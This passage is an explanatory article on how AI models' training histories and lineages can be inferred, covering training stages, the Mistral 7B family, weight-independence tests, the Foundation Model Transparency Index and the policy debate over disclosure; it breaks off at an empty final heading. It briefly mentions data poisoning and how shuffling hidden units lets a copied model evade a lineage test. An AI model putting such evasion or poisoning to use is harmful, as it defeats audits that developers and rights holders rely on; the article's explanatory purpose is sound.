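# Undisclosed training histories: what outsiders can still learn about how AI models are related and why they differ

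## What a training history is and how two models can be related

The training history of an AI model is the record of how its developers made it: the data, any earlier models they used, the stages of training, the methods and the compute (the amount of calculation used). Training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces a very large set of weights, the numbers that determine the model's outputs. A model with "7B" in its name has about seven billion weights. The weights contain no readable record of how they were produced, and the developers of the leading models now publish little about it.

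Outsiders have practical reasons to want to know a model's training history. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) describes a company that pays a contractor to adapt a particular model and wants to confirm that the delivered product derives from it. A rights holder may need to trace a licensed model through several generations of descendants. Both need to know a model's lineage, the chain of earlier models that contributed to it. An earlier model can contribute at almost any stage of training, so this section describes the stages first.

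### The stages of training

Each stage of training starts from the weights produced by the previous stage, which are saved in a file called a checkpoint. Developers do not agree on how many stages there are. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) counts three, while the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents a fully open model, lists six. Much of the difference comes from how developers label the stages. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on disclosure, avoids this problem by defining a stage broadly, as "each identifiable step that constitutes a substantive change to the model" (quoted in *What Carries Forward?*, 2026).

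Before any training, developers collect data. They gather web pages, code, scientific papers and other text, throw out what they consider junk or duplication, and settle the proportions. A complete record would name the sources and their dates, the filters and the final mixture. It would also identify any text that other models wrote, and name those models. The quantities can be enormous: the pretraining data in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. (A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, usually a word or part of one. Synthetic text is text that a program, usually another language model, generated.)

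Pretraining starts from random weights. The training program shows the model passages of text and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token a little better. Most of the model's knowledge and general command of language comes from this stage. A record of pretraining would cover the architecture (how the model's layers fit together), the order of the data, the learning rate (how large each adjustment is and how that size changes over time), the number of tokens and the compute. It would also include the random starting weights, which the main statistical test for common descent depends on.

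In mid-training, the model still predicts tokens, but on a narrower and more deliberately chosen set of data. The K2-Horizon team shifted the data toward long documents, reasoning, coding, instruction following and transcripts of AI agents at work, and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak over most of this stage. The Instella developers treat extending the model to longer texts as a separate stage. A record of mid-training needs to include both the new data mixture and the exact starting point, which may not be a single checkpoint. The K2-Horizon team averaged the last several checkpoints of pretraining and continued from the average.

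In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to respond to a request instead of merely continuing a text. They may also use fine-tuning to fix weaknesses they find in testing. The K2-Horizon team, for example, found gaps such as unfamiliar formats in agent software and designed a last round of fine-tuning to address them. The most important entry in the record is who or what produced the answers, since it was often another model.

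In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training pushes it toward those that earn a higher reward. Some rewards come from people or another model judging which of two answers is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which several of the models below went through, trains on such pairs directly. Other rewards come from checking the answer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compared mathematical answers with known solutions, ran code against test cases and rewarded it only if it passed all of them, and used programs to verify that replies obeyed the constraints in the prompt. A complete record would include the starting checkpoint, the prompts, the reward rules and any model that acted as judge. *Apertus 1.5* gives the starting points (after 4,200 steps of long-context fine-tuning for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2,700 for the 70-billion one) and releases the configuration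 of its prompt mixture. These late stages can change a model's performance considerably. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, Apertus scored 80.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 89.6 after reinforcement learning and a form of DPO.

Full records exist for some models. The Instella developers released checkpoints from all six training stages, along with the training configurations, data mixtures, code and evaluation protocols, so that others could reproduce or audit the model.

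### Descent, distillation and resemblance

Two models are related by descent when a developer made one from the other's weights, or made both from the weights of a common ancestor. A model that someone makes by changing the weights of an existing one is a derivative. There are four usual ways to make one:

- **Fine-tuning** continues the training on new data. A cheaper version leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, called an adapter.
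- **Pruning** removes weights, or whole layers. Meta pruned its Llama 3.1-8B to get starting weights for the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.
- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by some kind of averaging.
- **Quantization** stores each weight less precisely, so that the model takes up less memory.

Descent runs from parent to child. Ogawa and colleagues stress this direction because a measure of similarity gives the same number whichever order the models are compared in, so it cannot by itself show which developer copied from the other. Two siblings, each fine-tuned separately from the same parent, are also related by descent, although neither contributed anything to the other.

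Two models can also be related by distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) without copying the teacher's weights. The developer does not need access to those weights, only a large enough collection of the teacher's replies. A student that started from its own random weights may end up imitating the teacher's phrasing, reasoning habits and mistakes while sharing none of its weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) counts two models as independent if each began from its own random weights, even if one is a distillation of the other or both learned from the same data.

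Copied weights can also look unrelated to the originals. The layers of a language model contain small components called hidden units, whose numbering is arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues show that if someone reorders the units in a layer and rearranges the connecting weights to match, the model gives exactly the same outputs. But a position-by-position comparison of the two files will find little in common. An investigator therefore can't conclude from matching replies alone that somebody copied the weights, since one model may have been distilled from the other, or from mismatched files alone that the models are unrelated.

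Two models can also be related, more weakly, through shared training data. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) mentions OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW, which come from three separate developers. Each model trained on its own version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. None of the three was built from another's weights, but they trained on much of the same text, so their outputs should be somewhat similar.

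Finally, two models may have only their type in common. Architectures are public designs, so anyone can train a new model with an existing architecture. Zhu and colleagues assembled 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. Twelve were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, and nine had no connection with its weights. A shared purpose, such as writing code or chatting, is even weaker evidence of a connection between two models.

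### A documented family: Mistral 7B

The French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B in 2023. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, describe a seven-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, along with the company's own version for following instructions. Many others built on it. On the page for Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1*, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, at one point counted 1,159 adapters, 644 fine-tuned models, 114 merges and 152 quantized versions. A small part of the family looks like this, with each model indented under its parent:

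- Mistral 7B, the pretrained root
  - Mistral 7B SFT β, by supervised fine-tuning
    - Zephyr 7B β, by DPO
  - OpenHermes 2.5, by supervised fine-tuning
    - OpenHermes 2.5 pruned50, by pruning
    - NeuralHermes 2.5, by DPO
      - several quantized copies
      - NeuralPipe-7B, by merging with a second parent
  - OpenChat 3.5, by fine-tuning
    - TenyxChat-7B, by DPO

A model can be related to one model by descent and to another by distillation. To make Zephyr, Hugging Face first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on dialogues generated by ChatGPT (*Model Card for Mistral 7B SFT β*). It then applied DPO to 64,000 prompts with answers that GPT-4 had ranked (*zephyr-7b-beta*). Teknium's *OpenHermes 2.5* reports training on a million entries, most of them written by GPT-4. Both models therefore started from Mistral's weights and learned from OpenAI's models, so "which model does Zephyr come from?" has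 two correct answers, depending on whether one means descent or distillation.

Making a derivative can take very little compute. mlabonne turned OpenHermes into NeuralHermes in about an hour on one A100 graphics processor (*NeuralHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B*), and the result scores almost the same as its parent on general benchmarks (43.62% against 43.07% on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions). mgoin made the pruned version with SparseGPT, an existing pruning tool (*OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B-pruned50*).

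On the third branch, *Advancing Open-source Language Models with Mixed-Quality Data*, OpenChat's card for a later release of OpenChat 3.5, lists Mistral 7B as the base. The company Tenyx made TenyxChat by tuning OpenChat 3.5 further on UltraFeedback, the collection of ranked answers that Hugging Face also used for Zephyr. TenyxChat and Zephyr are thus cousins that also share training data, and an outsider who found them alike could not easily tell whether the shared ancestry or the shared data was responsible.

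A merged model has more than one parent, so it does not fit in a tree, where every model except the root has exactly one. Ogawa and colleagues leave merging out of their work for this reason. For example, mlabonne's *NeuralPipe-7B-slerp* names two parents, NeuralHermes and a model from the company OpenPipe, and gives the recipe for blending them, in proportions that vary by layer and by component. The OpenPipe model was already a merge. According to OpenPipe's *mistral ft optimized 1218* (2023), one of its ingredients was a model called OpenHermes-2.5-neural-chat-v3-3-Slerp. If that name is accurate, OpenHermes is an ancestor of NeuralPipe through both parents.

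Even this family's record is incomplete. The base-model field on Zephyr's page lists Mistral 7B, but Zephyr's immediate parent was the intermediate SFT model, so someone reading only that field would miss a generation. Tenyx describes its fine-tuning method as proprietary, and Hugging Face notes that the size and composition of Mistral 7B's training corpus are unknown. These pages are also self-reported. Ogawa and colleagues point out that uploaders can leave the base model blank and that nobody verifies what they enter. Still, the declared relations among nine Mistral models were detailed enough for Yax and colleagues to use them to check a method that infers family trees from outputs.

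### What an outsider can observe

When there is no confirmed record of a model's lineage, outsiders use lineage estimation, which means inferring the lineage from the model's weights or outputs instead of from its developer's account. What they can do depends on which of three levels of access they have.

An outsider with access to a model's weights (white-box access) can download the model, compare its weights with those of other models and watch its internal activity as it runs. This level also includes everything available at the lower levels. It does not include the training data or any record of what the developers did.

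The next level down is access to token probabilities. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and some services return these figures along with the text. The outsider can then choose both a prompt and a reply and find the probability the model assigns to that reply. If its three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the reply has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. (In practice people add logarithms, because the products soon become tiny.) Ogawa and colleagues call this gray-box access. Its advantage is that the figures involve no chance, so a second investigator who submits the same text to the same model gets the same numbers.

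Text-only access, or black-box access, means sending prompts and reading the replies. An outsider then has to estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly. If a model gives a certain word a probability of one in four, 32 requests will produce it about eight times, but six or ten would be unsurprising, so small differences between models are lost in random variation. Chat services add another difficulty by wrapping the user's prompt in text that the user does not control. Yax and colleagues judged that only 14 of the 45 closed models in their study could be given an exact passage to continue.

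### Hypothesis tests and p-values

Suppose an investigator compares the weights of two models and gets a similarity of 0.02, on a scale where identical models score 1. Whether this indicates a connection depends on what unrelated models usually score. If they almost never score above 0.001, even 0.02 is strong evidence of a connection.

A hypothesis test makes this comparison exact. It starts with a null hypothesis, an assumption that the investigator tries to discredit. Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent, as they would be if each model had been trained from its own random starting weights. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, so a small p-value means that the observed result would be unlikely if the weights were independent.

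To calculate it, the investigator needs to know how similar independent models would be, but training hundreds of them is far too expensive. Zhu and colleagues instead shuffle the first model's hidden units, whose numbering is arbitrary. Ordinary training treats all the units in a layer alike, so it is just as likely to produce a shuffled copy as the original. If the second model is independent of the first, the original order is no more likely to match it closely than a shuffled order is. But if one model descends from the other, unit 1 in the parent still corresponds to unit 1 in the child, and shuffling destroys the match.

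The investigator therefore makes a number of shuffled copies, *T*, and counts how many of them, *k*, resemble the second model at least as closely as the original does. The p-value, leaving aside ties, is

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1).

With 999 shuffles and none that does as well as the original, p is 1/1000.

The probability that two models are unrelated depends partly on how plausible a connection was before the test, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean that there is one chance in a thousand that they are unrelated. A large p-value does not establish independence either. Zhu and colleagues expect the test to miss a fine-tuned copy whose hidden units have been shuffled, because shuffling destroys the correspondence that the test detects. A distilled student with its own random start should not trigger the test, because it is independent under their definition.

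False alarms also increase with the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues examined 21 models, which make 210 pairs. Even if every pair were independent, the usual significance threshold of 0.05 would flag about ten of them as related. Anyone who screens a large collection of models for relatives therefore needs a much stricter threshold.

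## What developers disclose about training, and how that has changed

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it described the model's training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues, lists five datasets, with the size of each and its share of the training mixture. Filtered pages from Common Crawl made up 60% of the mixture, a collection of web pages called WebText2 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3%. The paper also gives the number of weights (175 billion), the number of tokens used in training (300 billion) and the compute. Even then, OpenAI did not say which books were in the two collections, which it labelled "Books1" and "Books2".

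OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 has no such table. The company declined to describe the model's size, architecture, hardware, compute, dataset or training method, citing competition and safety. It disclosed little more than that it trained GPT-4 on public and licensed data to predict the next token, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Two papers from one company can't establish a trend for the industry. For that, the main evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities have published in three editions. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large, general-purpose model on which other products depend.)

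### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each has made public about one flagship model. A company that submits a report chooses the model in consultation with the researchers, who choose it for the other companies. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover data, compute and training methods; another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and the 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use the model and what rules apply to them.

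To get the point for data size, for example, a company has to give a figure to at least one significant digit, such as 4 trillion tokens. A phrase like "large, diverse datasets" doesn't count. Two researchers score every indicator separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then sees its draft score and can object or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points in 2025.

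| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the information | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public documents | 37 | 12 and 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 33 and 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 14 and 95 |

Much of the jump between the first two editions comes from the change shown in the third column. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the 2023 indicators but asked companies to report on themselves. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This was a real gain for outsiders, but it depended on researchers asking and companies agreeing to answer.

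In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers the researchers contacted submitted reports. In 2025, only 7 of 23 did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that its team was too busy, and another said that it did not see itself as an AI developer.

### Whether disclosure has declined

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary of the latest edition of the index, reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 (40.69 before rounding). Most of that fall, about 11 points, comes from a change in which companies were scored. Five developers that had averaged about 63 in 2024 left the index, including two of its three highest scorers, and four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average published score of the nine companies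 in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only about 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2.

Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 9 were unchanged. Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, but now it must list the ones it specifically trained for in the later stages of training. They made other indicators easier to meet. They now ask for the five largest sources of each kind of data instead of every source, and they give credit to a company that explains that its cloud provider holds the energy figures. The net effect on the average score is hard to estimate.

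Scores also depend on who writes the report. Wan and colleagues found that the reports they compiled scored about half as high as those that companies wrote. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its upstream score fell from 15 to 0. Some of that fall may have occurred because Mistral did not take part, but the companies that did not take part also seem to be less open in general. On six indicators based on public information, such as released code or weights, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the companies that took part.

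One way around these problems is to compare what the same company published on the same subject in both years. The researchers found several plain reversals:

- In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the training compute of its flagship model (6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations), its energy use, its carbon emissions and the size of its dataset (1.2 trillion tokens). In 2025 it gave none of these for the successor.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024. In 2025 it named nobody.
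- Meta stopped describing its training stages and their objectives, and did not release a technical report for Llama 4.
- Mistral's flagship in 2024 was Mistral 7B, the open model whose descendants the previous section traced. In 2025 it was Mistral Medium 3, whose weights are closed.

A developer can lose a point without withholding much more than before. Meta said in 2024 that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it disclosed the type of chip and 7.38 million hours of total chip time, but not the number of chips, so Wan and colleagues count this as a partial reversal. The hours are probably more useful than the number of chips for estimating training compute.

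Six companies have appeared in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

All six scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but only OpenAI and Meta, the two highest scorers of the group in 2023, fell below their 2023 scores. The new indicators alone could explain the drops of 2 to 9 points at Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs. The drops at OpenAI (14 points), Meta (29) and Mistral (37) are harder to explain that way, especially given the reversals. Meanwhile, IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. It is therefore fair to say that transparency is declining at some of the most influential developers, but not at every company in the index.

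### What companies say about training

A company's total score is a poor guide to how much it discloses about training. In 2023 the researchers scored OpenAI on GPT-4, only months after the technical report that withheld nearly everything about how the company made it. OpenAI still received 48 points. The best scores that year ran from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. About two-thirds of the indicators concern the finished model and its use, and a company can do well on those while keeping its training history private. All indicators also carry the same weight, so disclosing how much water was used in training counts for as much as naming the models a company built on.

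The upstream indicators are more informative about training histories. In 2024 the average developer satisfied 46% of them. In 2025 the average was 9.2 out of 34, or 27%, and the median was 6. Mistral and Midjourney scored 0, while OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic scored between 1 and 3. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, shows that OpenAI earned its only upstream point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that Anthropic earned its three points for listing the ways it acquires data, describing its crawler, and explaining how it notifies users that their conversations may be used in training.

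The companies disclosed least about the data itself. Eight of the 13 scored zero on all five indicators for data size, languages, subject matter, outside access and replicability. The other five (Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer) gave a figure for size. Nine companies named their hardware provider, but only IBM and Writer published how much compute they used in the final training run. Wan and colleagues add that the developers whose models took the most compute to train, according to outside estimates, disclose the least about that compute.

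To check whether they had missed any documents, the researchers had an AI agent repeat the search for the six companies that sent no report. It found extra material on an average of 13 indicators per company, which suggests that searching by hand misses things. But nearly all of that material concerned the model or its use. On upstream indicators the agent added at most one item per company, so the low scores for training are probably not the result of a poor search.

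The "Model dependencies" indicator bears most directly on lineage. A company earns the point by naming every model from which its own model directly derives and stating the method, such as fine-tuning, merging or distillation, or by stating that there are no such models. Seven of the 13 companies earned it: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. The other six, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, scored nothing on any of the four indicators in this part of the index.

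A developer can earn the point for stating which models its own model derives from while disclosing very little. Anthropic earned it with one sentence, which says that it develops Claude models independently and does not derive or fine-tune them from "other frontier models". Read literally, this leaves open whether Claude 4 started from the weights of an earlier Claude. It also leaves open whether Claude 4 was distilled from another model, because on a separate indicator Anthropic declined to say which models wrote its synthetic training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google said that earlier and current models in the Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families had generated synthetic data for Gemini 2.5, but it earned no point for stating which models Gemini 2.5 derives from. OpenAI answered neither question for o3, its flagship at the time.

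The researchers judge whether a company's answer is clear and complete enough to earn the point. They have no access to training records and don't check whether the answer is true. A developer that started from someone else's weights and claimed otherwise would therefore earn the "Model dependencies" point.

### System cards

When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card or model card describing the model and its safety tests. For many closed models, the card is the main public source on training, but its passage on data tends to be short. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had consented, and data Anthropic generated itself. OpenAI's card for o3 lists public information, information from partners, and material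 from users, trainers and researchers. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 lists web documents, code, images, audio and video, plus instruction, preference and tool-use data for the later stages of training.

These passages cover more kinds of data than the GPT-3 table, partly because the models went through more stages. But they name no datasets and give no sizes or proportions. An outsider checking whether two of these models had trained on much of the same text could learn from the cards only that both had used the public web.

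The descriptions of the training stages are equally thin. Anthropic's card mentions pretraining, human feedback, training on a set of written principles and training for certain character traits. Stanford CRFM gave no point for this because the card does not set out a definite sequence of stages, and because Anthropic never made clear whether its older, fuller papers on training apply to Claude 4. The second objection matters to anyone trying to reconstruct a training history from published research, because a company may describe a method in detail without saying which of its products it used the method on.

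Companies sometimes publish model cards late, or not at all. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports on a letter calling on Google to recommit to publishing safety reports on a set timetable, after a delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's card for Llama 4 also drew criticism, for its brevity. OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because more capable ones already existed. Models that a company does not consider frontier may therefore have no public account of their training.

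Outsiders still cannot verify much of what the 2026 cards report. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because they depend on internal testing software, private methods or very large computing budgets, and it described such practices as common among the leading companies. Anthropic disclosed more than the other two about contamination, meaning test questions that turn up in the training data. This reveals only a little about training, since a company can report that a test leaked into its data without saying where the data came from. In the 2025 index, none of the 13 companies had adequately reported the overlap between its training data and its tests.

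Wan and colleagues expected companies' scores on training data to improve from 2026 onward, because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of that data. They aligned their index's data indicators with the official template for those summaries, so a later edition should show whether scores have improved.

### Developers that disclose more

IBM's score of 95 for Granite 3.3 is the highest in the index's history, and it includes all 34 upstream points. IBM was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, to release code with which others can train and run the model, and to describe its data in enough detail for others to replicate it. It also lets outside parties, such as auditors, see the data. It even itemised the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for trial runs to choose the training settings, $2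 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for the later stages. (The Stanford centre has partnerships with both IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues declare this and say that it did not affect the scores.)

Writer put the cost of its own model at $7 million to $8 million. These sums are small by the standards of the largest developers, and a company with less to lose from imitation may find it easier to be open. The type of customer may also matter, since the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Those businesses take on some of the risk when they build on a model, so they have reason to ask what went into it. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39.

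Companies that release their models' weights may still disclose little about training. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five companies with open-weight flagships scored 50 on average and the eight with closed ones scored 35, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which release weights, all finished in the bottom half. Anyone can download their models and still know little about the data used to train them.

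The fullest disclosures come from projects that the 2025 index leaves out, because it covers only companies. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the weights of its first OLMo model along with the pretraining data, the training and evaluation code, the training logs and hundreds of intermediate checkpoints (*OLMo: Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024). Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, whose later version appeared in the previous section. For the original 2025 release, they published the training code, the checkpoints and the scripts that rebuild the dataset from public sources.

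Outsiders can use records like these to search the data for a particular document, see how the model's behaviour changed from one checkpoint to the next, and test methods of estimating lineage. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion weights, less than half as many as GPT-3 had in 2020.

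## Four views on what to do about undisclosed training histories

Academic researchers and builders of open models mostly want developers to publish their training records. Many developers want to keep the records secret. Some policy researchers want developers to show them confidentially to a regulator or auditor and publish a summary. Some technical researchers try to infer what they can about how models were trained from the models themselves, whatever the developers decide.

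People can support more than one of these views. Rishi Bommasani, for example, helps lead the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which presses companies to publish more. As Wan and colleagues note, he was also one of the 13 people who wrote the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which calls for companies to keep documentation that they don't have to make public.

### Publish the records

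When one model outscores another on a mathematics test and each developer used its own secret data, outsiders can't tell whether the data, the architecture or the training method made the difference. Researchers can rule out the data if both models trained on the same set. EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models and datasets, gives an example in *The Common Pile v0.1*. The developers of RWKV and Mamba, two alternatives to the usual language-model architecture, used EleutherAI's earlier dataset, the Pile, as a common standard when they compared performance. EleutherAI adds that public data saves researchers from repeating each other's work and lets them check whether test questions leaked into the training data.

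Wan and colleagues make a similar scientific argument and add an economic one. Unless developers disclose what their models cost to build, which is very hard for outsiders to estimate, the market can't judge whether the industry's spending will pay for itself. They call transparency about AI companies an essential public good. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, uses the same term for open training data, which it compares to open-source software. In economics, a public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so private companies tend to supply too little of it. If training records are a public good, a developer that publishes them bears the whole burden while researchers, customers and rivals get most of the benefit. That is a reason to require publication by law rather than leave it voluntary.

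The other main argument is about accountability. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, in a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), joined 28 scholars and civil society groups in defending California's training-data law. They compare the summaries the law requires to ingredient labels on food. Many of their examples concern professional buyers, who may be liable for what a model does. A financial adviser may need to know whether a model learned from inside information, and a company in a regulated industry may need to know whether using a model could infringe copyright or break privacy law. The brief also describes failures caused by unrepresentative training data, which a buyer who knew what was in the data could anticipate. A traffic model trained only on weekday commutes would be wrong about weekends, and a diagnostic model trained only on patients over a certain age could miss life-threatening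 symptoms in younger ones.

The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, extends the argument from consumers to citizens in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about systems that increasingly shape public information, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly.

These arguments don't explain why the public should see the records when a regulator could review them on its behalf. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argues that some risks come to light only after the information is public, as when scientists discover that a long-used ingredient is toxic. A regulator asks about the risks it already knows of, but if the records are public, a researcher who suspects a new problem years later can check them for it. Hattingh also lists uses that are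 already clear. For example, the dates of the data show where a model's knowledge may be out of date, and the sources help researchers assess the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to make the model behave unsafely in certain circumstances.

Supporters of transparency disagree about what developers should publish. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a detailed list of a dataset's contents would omit the most important information, the developer's reasons for choosing them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Earlier research suggests that such choices can give too much weight to older, well-linked, English-language sources from institutions. Orr also warns that developers write their documentation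 afterwards, so it tends to present improvised decisions as an orderly plan. To meet this objection, a record would have to include the reasons for decisions and, ideally, the alternatives the developer rejected.

More detailed requirements also cost more to meet. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group with no obvious interest in protecting large AI companies, Mullin (2025), in *California’s A.B. 412*, opposed a bill that would make developers track and disclose every registered copyrighted work they used in training. Mullin called this "an impossible standard" and expected it to crush start-ups and leave the market to the biggest firms, which might be able to afford the work. The objection has much less force against a requirement to name the models that a new model derives from, since a developer should already know which ones they are.

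### Keep the records secret

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has explained its reasons for secrecy at length because it is suing to block California's law. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, summarises the central claim. According to xAI, the quality and uniqueness of training data are central to how well a model performs, so developers invest heavily in finding good sources that their competitors aren't using. xAI's complaint says that the datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). As Hattingh describes the claim, the secret lies in xAI's judgment about which datasets to use and how to use them, which the company protects with security measures and confidentiality obligations.

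A competitor that learned which sources and filters had worked could skip many of the developer's failed experiments. Data processing and trial runs made up more than half the cost of IBM's Granite 3 8B, and a complete record would have spared a rival most of the trial runs and perhaps some of the data work. Developers can't undo disclosure. They also have less reason to look for better methods if they expect rivals to copy their discoveries.

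Other developers make the same argument more briefly. OpenAI cited competition when it declined to describe how it made GPT-4, and Quartz reports that AI companies say disclosing too much about their technology would give competitors an advantage.

xAI also disputes that the public would benefit. According to Hattingh, it argues that most people would find the details unintelligible and uninteresting. It has described California's interest in the matter as "mere consumer curiosity", a phrase that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quote in order to reject. The company treats the choice of training data partly as an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of stories, and sees a law meant to expose "biased" models as interference with that choice. The advocates reply that bias in this context is a technical fault, as in the traffic model that knows only weekdays.

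The other reason developers give is safety, which OpenAI cited alongside competition in 2023. The argument is presumably that a full account of how to make a powerful model would also help people who want to make one without safeguards. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google justify some of their secrecy by citing security. But they point out that both companies disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft, which one might expect them to be especially guarded about. They think companies can disclose such measures in that much detail with little or no loss of security.

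The security argument seems more plausible for some parts of a training history than for others. A list of the websites a developer crawls most often could help an attacker decide where to plant poisoned text, though, as Hattingh says, the same list would help defenders assess the danger. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that one model began with the weights of another.

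Critics say developers have other reasons for withholding this information, and they often point to copyright. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* describes the threat of litigation as a commonly cited reason for sharing less about training data, and says that both companies and public-interest projects share less. The European Union and Japan allow training on copyrighted works without permission under certain restrictions, but the law in the United States is less clear. A developer that publishes a list of its sources may therefore be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. EleutherAI says that dozens of lawsuits have done little to change where developers get their data but have made them much less open about it.

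If copyright is the main reason developers withhold training histories, they may become more open once courts settle the law, or if legislators protect companies that disclose. Competition, the other possible main reason, will not go away in this way and may well get worse.

Open Future, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, suggests that companies may disclose little because they don't want to admit that they all rely on essentially the same public data for the main part of pretraining. In that case, a properly completed summary would reveal no real trade secrets. Open Future also suspected some companies of buying time until the European Union began to enforce its rules in August 2026. According to PPC Land, xAI acknowledges in its complaint that the datasets of many AI companies overlap, but insists that the differences matter commercially.

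Each argument partly weakens the case it is meant to support. If differences in data explain why one model performs better than another, as xAI says, then outsiders can't fully understand the models without knowing about the data, and the public interest in disclosure is larger than xAI acknowledges. If developers all train on much the same text, as Open Future says, publishing a list of sources would do them little harm, but outsiders would also learn little from it about why the models differ. To explain the differences, they would need other parts of the record, such as the filtering, the proportions of each source and the later stages of training.

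Those are also the parts that developers have the best reason to protect. Hattingh doubts that the high-level summaries California requires would reveal real secrets, because a company can say it filters its data without giving the rule it uses. But a record that allowed others to reproduce the model would have to include the rule. The competitive argument for secrecy is therefore weak against short summaries and much stronger against complete records, but the scientific argument for publication depends on fairly complete records.

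### Disclose the records in confidence

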